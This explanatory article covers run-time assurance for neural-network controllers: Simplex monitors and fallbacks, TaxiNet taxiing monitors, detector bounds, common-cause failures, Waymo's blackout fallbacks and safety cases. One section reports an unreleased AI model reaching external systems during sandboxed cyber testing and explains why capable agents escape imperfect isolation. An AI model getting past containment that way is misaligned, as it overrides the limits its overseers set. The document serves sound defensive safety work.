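Run-time assurance is the general name for checking a system during use and taking control away from it when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as restricting the learned controller's authority, so that it operates freely only while the conditions for its safety hold. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and update controllers during operation. It has four parts:

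- The primary controller, here a neural network, performs well but has no safety guarantee.
- The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers trust. It often just brings the system to a halt.
- The monitor measures the state and predicts where the next command would lead.
- The switch hands control to the fallback if the predicted state is unsafe.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes.

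*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule for a single time step as a formula. In slightly different symbols, the command that reaches the vehicle is

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{network}} & \text{if } F(s, u_{\text{network}}) \in \mathcal{S},\\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $F$ predicts the state one step later and $\mathcal{S}$ is the safe set. This set must contain only states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. A car travelling at 15 m/s one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it, so its state lies outside $\mathcal{S}$.

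The guarantee then follows one step at a time:

1. The vehicle starts in $\mathcal{S}$.
2. The network's command reaches the vehicle only if the next state is also in $\mathcal{S}$.
3. Otherwise the fallback acts. From any state in $\mathcal{S}$, the fallback leads to another state in $\mathcal{S}$.
4. The vehicle therefore never leaves $\mathcal{S}$, whatever the network does.

This argument assumes that the monitor measures the state correctly, the prediction is accurate and the fallback works, but it assumes nothing about the network.

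### When the switch has to happen

Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards an obstacle. The fallback is to brake at 6 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.5 s after the switch. The car needs a distance of

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15\times0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2\times6} = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25\ \text{m}$$

to stop, so the switch must come at least 26.25 m before the obstacle. If the monitor checks the distance only every 0.1 s, the car can travel another 1.5 m between checks, and the threshold rises to 27.75 m. If the sensor can also overstate the distance by 2 m, it rises to 29.75 m.

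On a wet road the brakes might manage only 3 m/s², and the stopping distance would be 45 m. A monitor with the dry-road threshold of 26.25 m would switch too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at 10.6 m/s, 71% of its original speed. A threshold of 45 m in all weather would be safe on both surfaces, but on dry roads the car would often brake for obstacles that the network was about to avoid.

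A formula like this is rarely available for an aircraft in gusty wind or a car among other cars. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* calls the design of the switching logic the key challenge in using Simplex. One approach is to calculate every state the vehicle could reach in the next short interval while it is operating, and to switch if any is unsafe.

The fallback can also be hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. Before the network's next command takes effect, a program simulates that command followed by the fallback's plan. If the whole path is safe, the program stores the plan and lets the command through. If not, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed. The fallback can therefore be another neural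 network, because its plans are used only if they pass the check. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the architecture is safe and apply it to groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, whose controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. This result covers the aircraft's path, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs covered one piece of advice at a time.

Other fallbacks are much simpler. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

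This method suits collisions with the ground because an altitude, a map and a model of the aircraft are enough to predict them. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) raises the more general question of whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. For example, a monitor that checks whether a car's camera has missed a pedestrian must itself detect the pedestrian, which is the task developers needed a network to do.

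### Monitors for a taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet's safety condition is easier to check, because a plane can find its distance from the centreline in several ways. Cofer, who worked at Collins Aerospace, presented a demonstration that surrounds the network with four monitors:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the GPS velocity over time to get the offset | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
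| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | If neither of the others is available |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the picture resembles the training data | To allow recovery after an intervention |

A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. The manager can act on the plane's current position or on where it would stop if it braked. SLOW gives the network time to improve its estimate and shortens the stopping distance. In the car example, halving the speed to 7.5 m/s reduces that distance from 26.25 m to 8.4 m. Intermediate measures matter because a halted plane can obstruct a runway, and one of the project's requirements was to minimise unnecessary stops.

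The team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning pictures and run at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon pictures and run at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and, according to Cofer, maintained safety. These two chosen demonstrations show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would fail.

In simulations by Fremont and colleagues, TaxiNet runs without monitors that started between about 1,350 m and 1,500 m along the runway typically missed the 1.5 m requirement by around 30 m. Another runway crosses there, and neither the centreline nor the edge markings are clearly visible. Training on more varied pictures did not fix this. A vision monitor that looks for the centreline could easily fail in the same place, but the GPS monitor doesn't need the markings.

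Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, measured how much a monitor and a fallback reduce such failures. They simulated a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s and counted it as off the runway once it was 10 m from the centreline. For three times of day and two kinds of weather, they estimated the starting states from which the plane eventually leaves the runway with TaxiNet steering. They then labelled each simulated picture by whether it came from one of these states, and trained a detector on the labelled pictures.

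These labels are based on the plane's eventual path rather than the size of the network's error. Some large errors were harmless because the plane later corrected its course, while some small ones grew until the plane left the runway. A detector based on error size would therefore have stopped the plane unnecessarily in some places and missed failures in others.

The detector learned from 240,000 pictures of three runways in the morning and at night. Chakraborty and colleagues used conformal prediction to set its threshold so that it would catch 99.5% of failure pictures, and tested it on evening pictures, including some from two new runways. The table gives results in per cent for three of the five:

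| Runway | Failures caught, clear / overcast | All pictures classified correctly, clear / overcast |
|---|---|---|
| Grant County (used in training) | 99.5 / 98.3 | 90.5 / 94.8 |
| Newark (new) | 98.1 / 98.8 | 89.0 / 91.1 |
| San Francisco (new) | 99.9 / 99.9 | 72.3 / 70.1 |

The detector fell short of the 99.5% target at Newark. The conformal guarantee did not apply because the calibration set contained no evening pictures. At San Francisco, the detector caught almost every failure but raised false alarms on more than a quarter of all pictures.

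Each time the detector flags a picture, the fallback reduces the plane's speed by 0.01 m/s. With this fallback, the share of starting states that lead off the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction. Slow braking may partly explain why the reduction wasn't larger. The system processes 25 pictures per second, so even continuous alarms slow the plane by only 0.25 m/s each second. At that rate, stopping from 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and 50 m. Over that distance, a plane that kept pointing 12 degrees away from the centreline would move about 10 m sideways, enough to take it from the centre of the runway to the edge. The percentages are estimates from a neural network that approximates the failure set in a simulator, so 14.83% is not a proven upper bound.

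### Adding up partial bounds

TaxiNet's detector and fallback each have known weaknesses, but together with a bound on ordinary errors they can still give a useful limit. Suppose a share $\beta$ of inputs is unfamiliar and the system is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of familiar inputs. The detector catches a share $r$ of unfamiliar inputs and sends them to a fallback with a loss of $c$. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every undetected unfamiliar input leads to one, the expected loss, ignoring false alarms, is at most

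$$(1-\beta)\,\epsilon + \beta\,[(1-r) + rc].$$

With 10% unfamiliar inputs, 5% error on familiar ones, 95% detection and a fallback loss of 0.05, the terms are:

| Source of loss | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar inputs | 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses | 0.1 × 0.05 × 1 | 0.005 |
| Unfamiliar inputs that go to the fallback | 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 0.00475 |

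The total is about 0.055. False alarms on a tenth of familiar inputs would add at most 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0045.

If the detector misses the new kind of input entirely, the limit rises to 0.145, the same as for that mixture without a detector. So the detection rate is the number most worth checking, but also the hardest to know, because no detector can guarantee a rate for every kind of unfamiliar input.

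If the 95% rate holds for whatever inputs arrive, the share of unfamiliar inputs matters much less. The limit is 0.074 when half the inputs are unfamiliar and 0.0975 when all of them are, so it stays below 0.1 for any mixture. Without a detector, the limits would be 0.525 and 1.

### Common-cause failure

An engineer might add a second detector that also misses 5% of unfamiliar inputs. If the two detectors fail independently, both miss the same input only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But if they miss the same inputs, the rate stays at 5%. An engineer who knows nothing about how the failures overlap can therefore guarantee only that the combined miss rate is at most 5%.

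In a common-cause failure, a single event defeats several protections at once. Even when such events are rare, they can account for most of the cases in which all the protections fail together. Suppose each of two monitors fails once in 1,000 uses, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables both. The monitors then fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

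The taxiing systems have several possible common causes of failure. Chakraborty and colleagues tested TaxiNet on a runway with yellow lines, which caused the network to fail. The detector did not predict these failures well because none of its training runways had yellow lines. They also tested disagreement among five versions of TaxiNet as a warning. The versions differed only in their random starting weights, and for some states they gave wrong answers with high confidence at the same time.

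Cofer's monitors use different sensors, which removes many shared causes of error, but they also exchange data. Small errors accumulate when velocities are added up to estimate position, so a sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s becomes a position error of 3 m after 30 seconds. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS monitor's position from time to time, and the inertial monitor takes its starting position from one of the other two. If the vision monitor misidentified an edge line as the centreline, the reset could copy the mistake into the GPS estimate. The monitors would then agree on a wrong position, and a selector that compared them would not detect the error.

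Repeated measurements can have the same problem. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) added a check that looks for patterns inside TaxiNet associated with errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. When a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. Of 11,108 pictures, 82.1% passed. TaxiNet put the plane's heading in the right one of three categories for 76% of the pictures that passed, compared with 70% of all pictures.

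In their model of the system, every picture has the same 17.9% chance of failing, independently of the one before. With a limit of ten, the probability that any given ten pictures all fail is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. But in fog, one failure makes the next much more likely, so the system could abort far more often than the model predicts. Aborting may well be the right response to fog. A condition that misleads the network without triggering the check is more dangerous, because the system would then accept one wrong estimate after another. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes no distribution shift, and they call relaxing this assumption a challenging task for future research.

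### When every car uses the same fallback

A single event can also trigger many fallbacks at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals (eWeek, *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, 2025). The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several of Waymo's driverless taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

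Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the rule often worked. But the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog. Waymo acknowledges that some of the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. The company, which has an interest in limiting its own blame, attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself.

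A queue can quickly turn a minor delay into a long one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff who handle such requests can answer 80 a minute. On an ordinary day 20 arrive each minute, and a car waits only as long as it takes someone to respond. If a power cut raises this to 120 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 every minute. After 15 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits seven and a half minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

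Stopping to check is a cautious choice for a single car and delays other drivers by a few seconds, but many stopped cars can block junctions, emergency vehicles and each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis that day. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

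The fallback loss $c$ in the formula for combined bounds is therefore not a constant, and an engineer who measured it by stopping one car at a time would not discover this. With the same numbers as before, the limit is $0.05 + 0.095c$, which is about 0.055 when $c$ is 0.05 and 0.0975 when $c$ is 0.5. If $c$ reaches 1, the limit is 0.145, and detecting an unfamiliar input is no better than missing it.

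As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since started giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also makes the cars rely more on their own software at the junctions where a second check once seemed necessary. A company can also plan for the worst demand in advance. If 800 cars could all send a request at once and staff can answer 80 a minute, the last car waits ten minutes, so the company would need more staff, fewer cars or a fallback that lets cars clear the road without waiting for an answer.

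### Tests that were not isolated

Developers also limit the damage when they test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to real systems. As long as the isolation is complete, nothing the agent does can affect anyone outside, even if it attempts an attack.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. A proof that an isolated agent cannot harm outside systems would still have been correct, but it would not have applied, because the agent was not isolated.

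Isolation is harder to maintain against a capable agent than against ordinary software. Suppose an environment has 10,000 possible routes out, and someone has accidentally left one open. A program that tries one route at random has a one in 10,000 chance of getting out, while an agent that tries them all is certain to. Years without an incident involving ordinary programs are therefore weak evidence that the environment will contain such an agent, especially in a test that rewards finding security flaws.

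In response, OpenAI said it was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions. Several barriers are better than one, since an agent that reaches the network may still lack the permissions to do anything there. But if one administrator's account or configuration file controls all the barriers, a single mistake can remove them all. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards. Pausing is also a useful fallback when nobody is sure which barriers still work.

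### Safety cases and official guidance

A guarantee for the whole system may depend on many claims about sensors, detectors, fallbacks and barriers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, but the debate about applying them to the most advanced AI systems is new.

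Cofer's team wrote an argument of this kind for the taxiing aircraft. The argument divides the claim that the architecture is safe into smaller claims, including that the monitors are diverse and that the selector and the contingency manager are correct. Software generated those two components from formal specifications, along with a proof of correctness. The claim of diversity needs other evidence, and the position resets are an obvious place to look for weaknesses.

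The limit of 0.055 also depends on four numerical claims being true at once, about the share of unfamiliar inputs, the error rate, the detection rate and the fallback loss. If an engineer has established each claim with 99% confidence, all four hold with at least 96% confidence. The claims need not be independent, because the probability that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the four separate 1% probabilities. However, 96% confidence in the limit is justified only if it doesn't depend on a fifth claim that was left out, such as that only a few cars will use the fallback at once.

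Conventional aviation rules are difficult to apply to neural networks. As Cofer explains, the software standard DO-178C requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else, but nobody can trace the individual parts of a trained network back to requirements. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft, offers a way to avoid this problem by placing monitors and a fallback around the "complex function" (here, the network). One aim is for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept the monitors as sufficient, so that a developer can change the network without recertifying the aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff from the FAA and Boeing, describe the thinking behind the standard's second revision.

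In its guidance on the learned component itself, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the operational design domain and monitor whether inputs stay inside it, among many other objectives. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines statistical tests with run-time monitors to help meet these objectives for an aircraft that follows a runway centreline. In a 2026 research report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues work through the safety argument for a system that aligns an aircraft with a runway. The report sets no requirements.

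ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that occur when nothing has broken, such as a working camera failing to detect a pedestrian in low sun. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk in known scenarios, and provide evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low. The standard sets no single numerical limit for all vehicles, so developers have to justify their own. A known scenario can also be unfamiliar at a different scale. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages, but the company is now adapting them to the current size of its fleet.
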